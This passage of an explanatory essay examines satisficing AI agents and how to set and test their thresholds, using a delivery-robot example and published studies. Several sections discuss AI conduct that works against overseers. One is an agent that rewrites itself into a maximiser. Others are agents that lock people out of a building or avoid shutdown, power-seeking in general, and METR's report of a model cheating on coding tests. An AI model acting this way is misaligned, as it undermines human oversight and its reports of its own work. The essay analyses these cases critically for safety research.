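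where r is the reward, γ is the discount on later rewards, B is an estimate of the return the agent has been achieving from the next state, and m is a margin of 0.5. If B is 5, an estimate of 9 counts as only 5.5. As the agent improves, B rises and so does the limit.

Four small networks learn separately in this way. A larger network then learns to reproduce their average, and finishes its training with Double DQN, a standard method that uses no threshold. The finished agent is therefore an ordinary maximiser, and the threshold is used only to help train it.

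Çiftçi compared Sat-EnQ with other methods on CartPole, a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart. The other methods included DQN, the standard deep Q-network, and Maxmin Q-learning, which uses several networks to limit overestimates. A run counted as a failure if its return was less than half the best possible.

| Method | Mean return | Standard deviation between runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|
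| DQN | 249 | 238 | 50% |
| Double DQN | 287 | 205 | 40% |
| Maxmin Q-learning | 301 | 178 | 35% |
| Sat-EnQ | 354 | 122 | 0% |

Sat-EnQ's variance was 3.8 times lower than DQN's. With random errors added to 10% of actions, Sat-EnQ kept 79% of its return, while DQN kept 63%. On a slippery grid, Sat-EnQ had a failure rate of 5%, compared with 80% for DQN.

The threshold seems to have reduced variation only when combined with averaging several networks. Without the threshold, half the runs failed again, but a single network trained with it had four times the variance of the full method, which would make it about as variable as DQN. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, averaging also gave steadier results, even without pessimism. In one test on familiar digits, accuracy varied by about 4 percentage points between single networks, but by only 0.01 points between repeats of the policy that used the average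 prediction. That comparison makes the averaged policy look steadier than it is, because its ten repeats reshuffled the same 2,000 networks instead of training new ones.

On Acrobot, where the agent must swing up a jointed arm and rarely gets any useful reward, Sat-EnQ got the worst possible score, −500, on every run, while DQN averaged −80. Çiftçi attributes the failure to cautious updates, which prevent the exploration needed to find rare rewards. Sat-EnQ's scores did not vary between runs, even though it never learned the task.

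The evidence comes from one preprint by a single author, on small tasks, and the paper has some inconsistencies. It gives ten as the usual number of runs, but ten runs can't produce the 35% failure rate it reports for Maxmin Q-learning. As printed, a term that should keep values from exceeding the threshold penalises values below it. The proof that clipping can't increase variance applies to clipping the whole target, including the immediate reward, but the algorithm clips only the next state's value. Other researchers would need to repeat the experiments before anyone relied on the figures.

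Çiftçi measured how much the return varied, not how much the behaviour varied. Two robots can both deliver 6 parcels a day and take different streets. None of the experiments described so far tested whether people can predict a satisficing agent's actions better than a maximiser's, or whether agents trained separately with the same threshold choose the same acceptable policy. Researchers could train many agents of each kind, put them in the same new situations and count how often agents of the same kind choose the same action. Until someone does this, the claim that thresholds make agents more predictable has no direct experimental support.

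## Would a highly capable satisficer still pursue extreme plans?

The delivery robot has only three routes, so the most dangerous thing it can do is drive route C. A more capable agent would have many more ways to deliver 5 parcels a day. It might take over rival robots, block other traffic or rewrite its own program, and the threshold rules out none of these. Supporters of satisficing expect that such an agent would have no reason to take these extreme measures. Critics reply that it would have no reason to avoid them either, and that some agents with thresholds would have a motive to take them.

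### The satisficer that becomes a maximiser

Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Satisficers want to become maximisers*, imagines an agent that makes paperclips and is content once the expected number reaches 9. If it is 90% sure that it has made 10, the expected number is 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it doesn't need to make more or keep counting the ones it has.

Armstrong then supposes that the agent can change its own program, and argues in three steps:

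1. A maximiser expects to make at least as many paperclips as a satisficer in the same position, because it always takes the best option and a satisficer sometimes doesn't.
2. If the satisficer has a plan that meets its standard, it can therefore also meet the standard by turning itself into a maximiser and leaving the job to that.
3. For an agent that can improve itself, this change may be simpler than carrying out a complicated plan, so it is the easier way to meet the standard.

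He concludes that satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximisers unless designers find a very good way to forbid the change.

The first step assumes that nobody treats an agent worse for being a maximiser, and Armstrong himself makes an exception for cases where someone does. A commenter on his post suggests that a satisficer might not try to take over the world because doing so would provoke opposition and could fail. But a maximiser can foresee opposition too, and would also keep its demands small if it expected to get more paperclips that way. The exception therefore protects people only if they can tell a maximiser from a satisficer.

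The first step also concerns the expected number of paperclips, and one very unlikely success can account for most of that number. Another commenter considers a plan with one chance in 10¹⁰⁰ of producing 10¹⁰¹ paperclips. The expected number is 10, so the plan meets the standard, although it will almost certainly produce nothing. An agent that maximises its capped return, min(G, 9), would reject this plan and make nine paperclips instead. It would also have reason to reject a successor that takes such gambles. Armstrong's argument therefore applies to an agent with a minimum for its expected return, but doesn't directly apply to one that maximises a capped return.

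The second step shows only that becoming a maximiser is acceptable to a satisficer, although the post's title says that satisficers "want" to do it. Whether the agent changes itself depends on how it chooses among acceptable plans.

In some cases, though, the agent can meet its standard only by changing. A commenter gives the example of Sally, a satisficer with a threshold of 9 paperclips who enters a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8 paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her 9, and if she refuses, she gets 10. Sally knows that she would accept the 9, since it meets her threshold, so she expects

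½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5

As a maximiser, the agent would hold out for the 10, and its expected payoff would be 9. Before the toss, the agent can reach the threshold only by rewriting itself as a maximiser.

Sally runs into trouble because she applies the standard separately to each decision. If she could choose a whole strategy before the toss and keep to it, she could decide to refuse the first prize without changing anything else about herself. Armstrong concludes instead that a satisficer choosing whole strategies would often already behave like a maximiser. That is true in this game because 9 is the highest average anyone can get. With a threshold of 8.5, Sally could accept the first prize and remain a satisficer.

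### What the change costs

Armstrong's third step depends on how the agent searches and how much work the change takes. A satisficer that takes the first acceptable option will rewrite itself only if it considers doing so before it finds another acceptable option. The new maximiser would still have to find and carry out a plan, and would probably search for longer. The delivery robot already knows that route A meets its standard, so becoming a maximiser would only add to its work.

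A designer can include the costs of search and change in the agent's objective. Suppose an ordinary plan makes 10 paperclips and uses computing time worth 1 paperclip, which leaves 9. If a maximising successor would make 12 but use computing time worth 4, the net result is 8 and the change no longer meets the standard. But if the successor could make a million paperclips, subtracting 4 would make no difference. These costs therefore deter an agent that would gain little from maximising, but may not deter a highly capable one, which could gain a great deal.

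Preventing an agent from editing its own program doesn't remove the risk either. Commenters on Armstrong's post point out that a satisficer could build a separate maximiser to gather resources for it, and the maximiser might carry on after the satisficer had reached its threshold and stopped. A machine that merely copied itself and made paperclips could also be very dangerous without maximising anything.

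One possible fix is to require that the expected number of paperclips never falls below 9 again. According to a reply in the same discussion, the agent could satisfy this by blinding itself or switching itself off, because its estimate cannot fall without new information. The designer might accept an agent that switched itself off, but not one that kept running blind.

### Counting the paperclips again

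Armstrong's agent can stop when it is 90% sure of having ten paperclips, but an agent that maximises its probability of reaching a threshold cannot, because greater certainty is always better for it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom makes this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014) about a machine whose goal is to make one million paperclips. A reasonable machine never assigns exactly zero probability to having failed, so counting again has a higher expected utility than halting, and it could go on using resources to recount forever. A smaller goal wouldn't help. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to the book, applies the same argument to ten paperclips.

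Suppose the agent starts with a 1% chance of having miscounted, and each recount reduces that chance to a tenth of what it was. The first recount raises its probability of success by 0.9 percentage points, the second by 0.09 and the third by 0.009. The gains shrink quickly but never reach zero, so if the agent faces no penalty for using resources, it keeps counting.

Even a tiny penalty for using resources limits the recounting. If each recount carries a penalty of one millionth of the value of success, the agent stops after the fourth, because the fifth would gain less than the penalty. An agent with a capped return has the same motive to keep counting, since extra certainty raises its average return too, and the same penalty would stop it.

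The penalty is much less effective at restraining an agent that faces other threats to its goal. If there is a 5% chance that people will take the paperclips away, the benefit of removing that risk is 50,000 times the penalty for a recount. An agent that could remove it by locking people out of the building would still do so, unless the designer had also penalised that heavily enough. Bostrom says his argument doesn't cover machines with a special kind of motivation, or with goals that penalise plans for affecting too much of the world. The low-impact agents described earlier have such a penalty, and how well it protects people depends on how well it measures impact.

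### A ceiling as well as a floor

Armstrong returned to the problem in 2017 with a satisficer that must keep its expected utility between a lower and an upper limit. If the limits are 9 and 11 paperclips, turning into a machine that expects to make a million would break the upper limit. The aspiration-based designs described earlier also rule out excess in this way.

This agent could still turn itself into a maximiser of something else. For example, its successor might assign a value of 1 to any outcome with 9 to 11 paperclips and 0 to every other outcome. It would make about ten paperclips and then, by Bostrom's argument, keep checking that it had made them. So Armstrong claims only that his design does not become a maximiser directly, and he doesn't present it as a useful machine.

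He does show that the two-sided standard permits behaviour very different from maximising. In one example, chance sets the values of two options, and the agent sees both before it chooses. Under one acceptable policy, the agent takes the better option if both values exceed a certain level and otherwise picks at random. No natural utility function would lead a maximiser to behave this way. If the agent cannot modify itself, it may even prefer not to learn the values, depending on how it breaks ties.

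Like the delivery robot's parcel target, the ceiling doesn't limit side effects, so the agent could use a city's electricity supply to make ten paperclips.

### Why larger sets of options tend to win

The arguments so far concern what a satisficer might do with one particular goal. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider many goals. They extend earlier work showing that maximisers tend to keep their options open, and prove that satisficers have a similar tendency.

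Their example comes from the video game Pac-Man. If Pac-Man goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can end up with either a cherry or an apple. The three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0, in some order. A satisficer with a threshold of 3 picks at random among the outcomes worth at least 3, so it always has two to choose from:

| Death | Cherry | Apple | Satisficer's chance of surviving | Maximiser's chance of surviving |
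|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | 1/2 | 1 |
| 10 | 5 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 10 | 0 | 5 | 1/2 | 0 |

The satisficer is certain to choose one of the two fruits in two of the orders, and chooses a fruit half the time in the other four. Death is never the more likely result. Averaged over all six orders, the satisficer survives two thirds of the time, exactly as often as the maximiser. (The caption in the paper claims that two thirds of the orders strictly favour survival, which is true of the maximiser. For the satisficer, only a third do, and the rest are ties.)

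The general theorem compares a small set of outcomes with a larger one that contains n copies of it. Each copy is made by swapping the labels of outcomes, such as "death" and "cherry". For any utility function, Turner and Tadepalli consider every way of reassigning its values to the outcomes. They prove that at least n times as many reassignments make the satisficer more likely to choose from the larger set as from the smaller one. In the example, n is 2, and two reassignments favour the larger set while none favour the smaller.

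Having more options isn't always enough for the theorem to apply. Suppose going right offered two lotteries instead, one with a 30% chance of the cherry and a 70% chance of the apple, and the other with the chances reversed. Neither lottery is a copy of certain death, so the theorem would not apply.

Turner and Tadepalli call a decision procedure retargetable if changing its goal can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another. Their result covers every procedure that chooses only by expected utility, including one that aims for the worst outcome. An agent that aims for a utility of exactly 5 would also survive in four of the six orders. A quantilizer that keeps only the best third of the outcomes would too, if its base distribution makes all three equally likely.

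Death in the game stands for any outcome that leaves an agent with nothing further to do, such as being switched off. Turner and Tadepalli connect their theorem to power because staying on and having more resources both keep more outcomes within reach. They expect the tendency to seek power to grow with ability. In another game, Montezuma's Revenge, the standard deep Q-network explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no change of reward can send it elsewhere. Algorithms that explore better can reach other rooms, and most ways of assigning rewards to what they could see would lead them out of the first room.

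Random choice among acceptable outcomes can even make a satisficer harder to switch off than a maximiser. Suppose shutdown is worth 10 and 99 other outcomes are worth 5 each. The maximiser shuts down, but a satisficer that finds all 100 outcomes acceptable and picks one uniformly at random shuts down only one time in a hundred.

This reverses if the satisficer breaks ties by shutting down whenever shutdown is acceptable. It then shuts down in all of these cases, and in four of the six orders in the table. The theorem doesn't cover this rule, because the rule depends on which outcome is shutdown as well as on the utilities. How the agent chooses among acceptable options therefore matters at least as much here as the threshold.

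### What counting goals leaves out

The theorem counts each possible reassignment of a utility function equally, regardless of how likely designers are to choose it or training is to produce it. If most designers gave shutdown a high utility, the goals in use could be quite different from the full set of possible ones. Turner and Tadepalli acknowledge that they have not proved that people will build power-seeking agents with harmful goals.

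The philosopher David Thorstad (2024) argues in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* that people want to know what will happen given the choices designers actually make, and that a theorem that ignores those choices shows at most that designers need to exercise some judgement. He also lists Turner and Tadepalli's work among results about keeping options open or avoiding shutdown, which are not yet about gaining power. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that agents will seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. Thorstad compares power to money, which is useful for almost any purpose, though most people who want it would not rob a bank.

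Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026) developed the criticism with a thought experiment. A designer replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains copies of everything the agent could do outside, so by the counting argument, most agents will go there. Either designers have an easy way to make agents harmless, or a sophisticated agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, in which case counting states is a poor way to predict its behaviour.

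The same difficulty affects the random satisficer. If it has two acceptable outcomes in the outside world and one shutdown state, it shuts down a third of the time. If the designer divides shutdown into eight acceptable dream states, the agent ends up in one of them 80% of the time, although nothing important has changed.

Thorstad also questions whether an agent could easily have had one of the reassigned goals. Suppose someone values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Upbringing and moral learning made the reverse values unlikely, and adding more ways to harm her doesn't make them likelier. Thorstad directs these points at the earlier theorem about maximisers, but expects many of them to apply to its successors. They weaken the inference from what holds for most possible goals to what probably holds for a particular agent, without refuting the mathematics.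 They also leave open how reliably training gives an agent the goals its designers intended.

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) is more mixed in its assessment of such theorems. It proves that no suitable notion of power ranks all of an agent's options, so in many situations the tendency to seek power doesn't predict what the agent will do. It also argues that the predictions improve when agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. On that view, the theorems are more informative about the highly capable agents that worry people than about weak ones.

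### Cheating to pass

Thorstad reports a conversation with the language model GPT-4o as evidence that capable systems won't pursue a goal by any means necessary. He asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours for research in order to cure cancer quickly, and it refused on moral grounds. But a model's refusal of a monstrous plan is weak evidence about whether it would break the rules to finish an ordinary task.

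Coding tests offer some evidence on whether a highly capable satisficer would still pursue extreme plans. Many of these tests are pass-or-fail, so an agent gains nothing by doing better than a pass, yet agents still cheat. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had evaluated with the same basic set-up. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods that the task forbids.

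METR wanted to estimate the model's time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, that the model completes half the time. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people between a few minutes and a day. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
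|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, the usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | beyond the test's reliable range |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

The results show that capping the score does not stop a capable model from cheating to pass, because a pass obtained by undetected cheating earns the same score as a legitimate one.

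METR's results don't show that satisficing causes cheating. METR tested a finished model and did not report how OpenAI had rewarded it in training, so the behaviour may have little to do with pass-or-fail rewards. METR also thinks that prompts and task wording can affect how often models cheat. It did not compare capped scores with uncapped ones, and its tests focused more on the model's capabilities than on its inclinations. Exploiting a flawed test is also different from seizing resources or resisting shutdown.

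A model trained to pass a test as often as possible would be maximising a probability, like Bostrom's paperclip machine. If honest work passes 60% of the time and cheating passes 95% of the time, that model cheats. A satisficer that needs only a 50% chance of passing can work honestly, but if it chooses at random between the two methods, it cheats half the time. If the designer raises the threshold to 80%, only cheating meets it.

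## How should the threshold be chosen?

The operator of the delivery robot set the limit at a 2% collision risk per day. Over 240 working days that comes to about five collisions a year, and no experiment with the robot can settle whether five is too many. That depends on how bad the collisions are, who gets hurt and what people get in return. Once somebody has decided what is acceptable, the remaining technical task is to find the threshold that makes the agent behave as agreed. In practice, designers often skip the decision, try several thresholds and keep the one whose results look best.

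### Acceptable to whom?

Bragg and Habli (2018), in *What is Acceptably Safe for Reinforcement Learning?*, outlined a safety case, the structured argument engineers use to justify deploying a system. Its top claim is that the learning system is "acceptably safe". Supporting claims are that the system is safe as it stands, that it stays safe when learning changes its behaviour, and that it can otherwise move safely into a fail-safe state. Nobody can test these claims until someone defines "acceptably safe". Bragg and Habli therefore ask who the users and other affected people are, what they value, and how to share the risks and benefits fairly. They offer no procedure for settling disagreements.

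Bragg and Habli also ask whether it is enough for the benefits to outweigh the risks. A policy that delivers 1,000 more parcels a year and injures one more pedestrian might pass that test, but the pedestrian is harmed for the customers' benefit. A very strict standard, however, can eliminate the benefit of using a learning system, and they warn that it can even reduce safety by preventing the agent from learning which action is safest.

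### As low as reasonably practicable

Safety engineers faced these questions long before learning agents existed. British law expects employers to reduce risks until they are "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. Guidance from Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), titled *ALARP "at a glance"*, takes its definition from a 1949 court judgment. An employer must adopt a precaution unless the money, time or trouble it takes is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes. For example, it would be grossly disproportionate to spend £1 million to spare five people bruised knees, but not to prevent an explosion that could kill 150.

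HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, since withdrawn, applied the ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") principle to sites with major accident hazards and divided risks into three bands. An operator must reduce an intolerable risk almost regardless of cost. A broadly acceptable risk normally requires only established good practice. Risks in between are tolerable if they are ALARP. The British defence ministry, MOD (2013), stresses that "tolerable" does not mean "acceptable", because people put up with a tolerable risk for its benefits and keep trying to reduce it. The bands began in the nuclear industry, and HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* extended them to other industries.

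To compare a precaution's cost with its benefit, the COMAH guidance values preventing one death at about £1.65 million (a 2008 figure), so a brake with a 1% chance of preventing a death is worth £16,500. The guidance mentions a suggested upper limit of 10 for the ratio of cost to benefit. At that limit, the operator would have to fit the brake even if it cost £165,000. According to ONR's *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), the nuclear regulator uses the same factor as its starting point for high risks, but has no algorithm for deciding when a cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit.

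This differs from an ordinary constraint, under which the agent has no reason to reduce risk any further once it is within the limit. Suppose the operator considers a collision as bad as losing 20 parcels. The robot can reduce its risk in two steps:

| Change of route | Parcels lost per day | Collisions avoided per day | Value of avoiding them, in parcels | Ratio of loss to benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
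| From C to B | 3.4 | 0.04 | 0.8 | 4.25 |
| From B to A | 1 | 0.008 | 0.16 | 6.25 |

If "gross" means a ratio above 5, the robot must give up C but may keep B. If it means a ratio above 10, the robot must take A. The plain 2% limit would let it take C one day in four. A designer can get the ALARP behaviour by keeping the limit and subtracting a fixed penalty for each collision, here 5 × 20 = 100 parcels or 10 × 20 = 200. The 20 parcels and the factor of 5 or 10 are still value judgements, but people outside the laboratory can understand and dispute them.

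An overall average also doesn't show who bears the risk. ONR considers the most exposed individual separately from accidents that could harm many people. Under the COMAH guidance, hospitals, children or elderly people nearby may justify a higher factor, and MOD allows separate criteria for different groups. A robot with a 1% daily risk of collision across the city might cause most of its collisions at one school crossing. A company with 1,000 such robots should expect ten collisions a day.

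### From a requirement to a number

Recent guidance for learning systems concentrates on the technical task. Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025), in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, adapted an existing assurance method to reinforcement learning and tried it on a simulated delivery vehicle. They set three limits, and an independent team's test plan included 500 missions with random starts and 250 that began close to an obstacle:

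| Limit | Reason | Random starts | Starts near the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal with energy left in at least 60% of missions | Knowledge of the task | 60.8% | 57.6% |
| Spend at most 20 time steps in unsafe zones | A hazard study found substantial risk to the goods from about 20 steps | 15.5 steps | 23.5 steps |
| Collide in at most 10% of missions | Recovering a damaged vehicle endangers staff | 5.4% | 7.6% |

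The method assumes that the safety requirements are correct and relies on the wider safety case for evidence that they are. The example gives a reason for limiting collisions, but not for choosing 10% rather than 5%.

Translating the requirements also involved choices. The limit on unsafe zones seems to cover every mission, but the tests apply it to an average, and many missions can exceed 20 steps when the average is 15.5. The vehicle met all three limits on random starts but missed two near the obstacle, so whether it is good enough depends on which starts the requirements cover. Errors can also enter when the formula is written. As printed, the conditions for the automatic checker require a collision in at least 60% of missions and allow the vehicle to reach its goal in at most 10%, although the reported results fit the intended meaning.

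### Calibrating a score against judgements

Most people can't interpret a reward model's score, so designers calibrate it by checking how judges rate outputs with different scores. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs*, the paper that introduced SITAlign, did this for harmlessness. A language model answered safety prompts, and a reward model gave the answers harmlessness scores between −36 and 0. GPT-4 then judged answers from each of six equal score bands. It rated over 90% of the answers scoring at least −12 as harmless, and the paper proposed −12 as an example of a good-enough score.

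Up to a tenth of the accepted answers were therefore harmful in GPT-4's view. A service that gave a million such answers a day could give 100,000 harmful ones, and the percentage does not distinguish rude remarks from instructions for making a poison. People might also judge the answers differently from GPT-4. The paper suggests using human feedback, where available, to refine the threshold.

The sample seems small as well. If each band held 20 answers, as the description suggests, only 40 scored at least −12. Four harmful answers out of 40 would be compatible with a true rate from about 3% to 24%. Equal-sized bands also don't match the mix of scores in normal use. If most accepted answers score barely above −12, the harmful share could be higher than in the test.

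The paper calibrated the threshold by having GPT-4 judge single answers that scored above −12, but SITAlign requires only an average of −12 over possible continuations. The 90% figure therefore doesn't apply to the answers SITAlign produces.

A larger sample with human judges would fix some of this, but someone would still have to decide how many harmless answers to give up to avoid a harmful one. Suppose people judge 1,000 answers and find 60 harmful ones among the 600 that score at least −12, but only 9 among the 300 that score at least −6. Raising the threshold from −12 to −6 would remove 51 harmful answers and 249 harmless ones, or about five harmless answers for each harmful one.

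Asking people directly whether an answer is unsafe gives the score a fixed meaning, which comparisons between answers cannot do. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* assumes that people call an answer with cost c unsafe with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−c))

According to the formula, half of people object to an answer with a cost of 0, and one in ten objects to an answer with a cost of −2.2. A designer who will accept objections from one person in ten can therefore set the cost limit for each answer at −2.2, provided the formula describes people's judgements well.

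### At least as good as now

A designer who cannot set an absolute threshold can require the agent to do at least as well as the policy already in use. Similarly, the UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) requires employers who want to depart from recognised good practice to show that their own measures control the risk at least as effectively.

The experienced drivers in the earlier example averaged 6.74 parcels a day with a collision risk of 0.92%. If that risk becomes the robot's limit, the robot can take route B on 90% of days and route A on the rest, and average 6.9 parcels a day. The limit is feasible if the robot can copy the drivers, because their policy meets it. Designers don't have to choose a penalty for collisions, but by adopting the limit they accept the drivers' record as good enough.

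The operator also has to measure that record. Nine collisions in 1,000 days would be compatible with a true risk of about 0.4% to 1.7%. To allow for this uncertainty, the operator might accept a new version of the robot if it seems at most 0.1 percentage points riskier than the last one. After ten versions, the risk could rise from 0.92% to 1.92%. Comparing every version with the original drivers prevents these small increases from adding up.

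Outcomes can get worse even when the totals stay equal. For example, a robot with the same collision rate as the drivers would do more harm if they mostly scraped parked cars and it mostly hits pedestrians.

### Letting the threshold move

A designer can apply Simon's rule during training, raising the threshold whenever the agent meets it and lowering it when the agent cannot. Suppose the robot's threshold starts at an average of 5 parcels a day and moves by half a parcel each month. Route A is good enough at first, but later the robot needs B, and eventually C. Within a year the threshold hovers around 10.4 parcels, the most that any route can average, and the robot behaves like a maximiser.

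This adjustment is harmless, and even useful, if the threshold was only meant to reduce search, but it defeats the threshold's purpose if that was to stop the agent from over-optimising a proxy.

Limits on harm tend to loosen over time. For example, a robot early in training breaks a 1% collision limit because it hasn't yet learned to avoid collisions. If the designer treats every failure as a sign that the limit is infeasible, they will loosen it before the robot has had a chance to meet it. And if training maximizes the agent's total reward across several adjustments, the agent can gain from failing early, because each failure leads to a looser limit.

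HSE's practice suggests a way to avoid this. It accepts weaker controls when sound evidence shows that a hazard is less dangerous than thought, and presses for stronger ones when the hazard is more dangerous. Employers can use cost as a reason not to take further precautions while a risk is tolerable, but hardly at all once it is intolerable. The designer of a learning agent could similarly let a threshold that guides search change with the agent's results, but change a limit on harm only when people learn something new about the harm.

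### How much the number matters

*Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO* trained a language model with four different limits on average cost and scored the answers with separate reward and cost models. Higher scores are better in both columns:

| Cost limit | Harmlessness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 2.47 | −12.34 |
| 1.495 | −3.05 | −9.96 |
| 1.5 | −4.54 | −4.26 |
| 1.6 | −5.63 | 1.66 |

Each loosening of the limit made the model more helpful and less harmless, but the size of the effect was erratic. Raising the limit by 0.005, from 1.495 to 1.5, increased helpfulness by 5.7 points, more than twice the gain from raising it by 0.095, from 1.4 to 1.495. Some of this may be chance, because training lasted only 20 steps and the table has one result per limit, with no measure of the spread between runs.

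The scores are also hard to reconcile with the paper's view that the adjustable multiplier is an improvement. A version with a fixed multiplier of 3, tested on the same prompts with the same scoring models, scored 10.60 for harmlessness and 0.14 for helpfulness, which is better on both measures than the three tighter limits. The trade-off runs in the direction theory predicts, but the exact figures deserve little weight.

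The paper uses a cost limit of 1.495 because it gave "a good helpfulness-harmlessness trade-off". That is a value judgement, and others can't easily examine it because the cost scale has no everyday meaning. The model used to enforce the limit in training is also different from the one used to score harmlessness, so readers cannot check the scores against the limit.

Without retraining the agent for every limit, designers can estimate how strongly the objective responds to the threshold. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* notes that a constraint's multiplier measures this sensitivity. At the robot's 2% limit, where the multiplier is 85, loosening the limit by 0.1 percentage points would gain about 20 parcels a year and cause 0.24 more collisions.

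### Can past data show where to stop?

For a threshold on a proxy reward, the designer would like to know where further optimisation starts to do harm. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate this point in advance for general-purpose AI systems. Their argument runs as follows:

1. Training never satisfies its objective exactly, because the network, the data and the computing time are all limited.
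2. The objective is itself only a proxy, because nobody can write down everything that people want.
3. Recent theorems suggest that the outcome of strong optimisation depends on extreme cases. If extreme errors in the proxy are rarer than extreme values of the true goal, optimisation stays useful. If they are more common, it becomes useless or harmful.
4. To know which case applies, a designer would need to know how common extreme errors are, and that would require a formula for the true goal.

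An invented example shows how raising the threshold can suddenly lower true quality. Suppose the true quality of possible models follows a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy measures it perfectly, except that one model in 1,000 has a flaw that adds between 10 and 1,000 points to its score. The top 10% of models by proxy score have an average quality of about 1.7, and the top 1% about 2.4. The top 0.1% are almost all flawed, and their average quality is 0, no better than a random pick. A designer who examined 100 models would have a 90% chance of seeing no flawed ones, and so no warning of this drop.

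Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the theorems cover only particular families of distributions, so their claim that harm is the plausible default for general-purpose systems is a conjecture. Their last step also needs more support, because people can judge samples of a system's behaviour without a formula for what they want, and designers find proxy points by training past the peak and looking back. But such a measurement describes a completed run, and a new model or new data can move the peak.

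Maier and colleagues propose stopping optimisation early, with a safety margin, or limiting the model's capacity. But a designer who doesn't know where the breaking point is can't measure a margin from it. The designer can instead keep the agent within the range of scores that people have already checked. In the example, the best of 100 models would score about 2.5. A ceiling there would exclude every flawed model, since they all score far higher, even if the designer didn't know the flaw existed.

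The ceiling works here because the flaw produces extreme scores. If the flaw added only 2 points, most flawed models would score below 2.5 and pass. Optimising up to the ceiling would also make flawed models more common, because a model that scores 2.5 would be flawed about one time in 50 instead of one in 1,000. The 100 models the designer examined would probably show no sign of this, so people would have to judge new models near the ceiling to discover it.

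## How can one check that an agent meets the threshold?

Suppose the delivery robot has a 2% limit on its daily collision risk and has one collision in 100 test days. Its measured risk is 1%, but it may have been lucky. A robot with a true risk of 4.6% would have no more than one collision in 100 days about 5% of the time. To show that an agent meets a threshold, a tester has to show that an agent below the threshold would be unlikely to do as well on the same test.

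### Counting days without a failure

The simplest test allows no failures at all. If an agent fails in a fraction p of episodes, its chance of getting through n independent episodes without failing is

(1 − p)ⁿ

To be 95% confident that an agent's failure rate is below 1%, a tester needs to run n episodes without a failure, where 0.99ⁿ is at most 5%. Solving for n gives 298.07, which Process Excellence Network's *Pocket Stats, part 3* rounds up to 299. Running 100 episodes is not enough, because an agent that fails 1% of the time would complete all 100 without a failure 37% of the time.

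| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free episodes needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in a million | about 3 million |

The Python library `reliability` gives the same figure for 0.1%. At 240 working days a year, the delivery robot would need about 15 months to pass the 1% test and over 12 years for the 0.1% test. Running 299 robots for one day would be faster, but the episodes wouldn't be independent because all the robots would drive in the same weather.

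People easily confuse the failure rate with the confidence level. In *Binomial Distribution*, a US Army Research Laboratory report for statisticians, Collins (2010) states that 29 runs without a failure, or 46 with one, are enough to show 95% reliability with 90% confidence. Those numbers show 90% reliability with 95% confidence. Showing 95% reliability with 90% confidence takes 45 runs without a failure.

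A strict test also rejects many good agents. Route A has a collision risk of 0.2%, but a robot that always takes it would get through 299 days without a collision only 55% of the time. If the tester allows one collision, the test needs 473 days, and the same robot passes 76% of the time. The tester has to choose between these tests beforehand, because someone who starts with the 299-day test and switches to the longer one after a collision would pass a robot with a 1% risk about 7.6% of the time, instead of 5%.

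### Picking the winner

Developers usually test several policies. Suppose they have 20, each with a failure rate of 1%, and run 299 episodes with each. Any one policy has a 5% chance of finishing with no failures, but the chance that at least one does is 64%. With 100 policies, it is over 99%. A developer who keeps a policy because it had no failures is therefore choosing mostly on the basis of luck.

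The same thing happens when developers score many policies on one fixed set of data. Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2017) show in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* that if each policy has a probability δ of wrongly appearing safe, the probability of choosing an unsafe one can be as high as δ times the number of policies. Training makes this worse because it compares a huge number of policies and adjusts them to fit the data. A model's performance on its training data is therefore weak evidence of whether it meets a threshold.

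One remedy is to make each test stricter. With 20 policies, the developer can allow each a 0.25% chance of wrongly passing, which takes 597 failure-free episodes per policy instead of 299. Choosing one policy by any method and then testing it once on new data usually takes fewer episodes.

### The Seldonian framework

Thomas and colleagues built this remedy into the learning algorithm. They named their framework after Hari Seldon, a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*, and published it in *Science* in 2019. The user supplies a measure of harm, a threshold for it and a tolerance δ. The algorithm must then return a policy that exceeds the threshold with a probability of at most δ. A typical Seldonian algorithm has four steps:

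1. It splits the data into two parts.
2. It uses the first part to choose one candidate, looking for the best performance among policies that it predicts will pass the test.
3. It uses the second part to compute an upper confidence bound on the candidate's harm.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound is within the threshold. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

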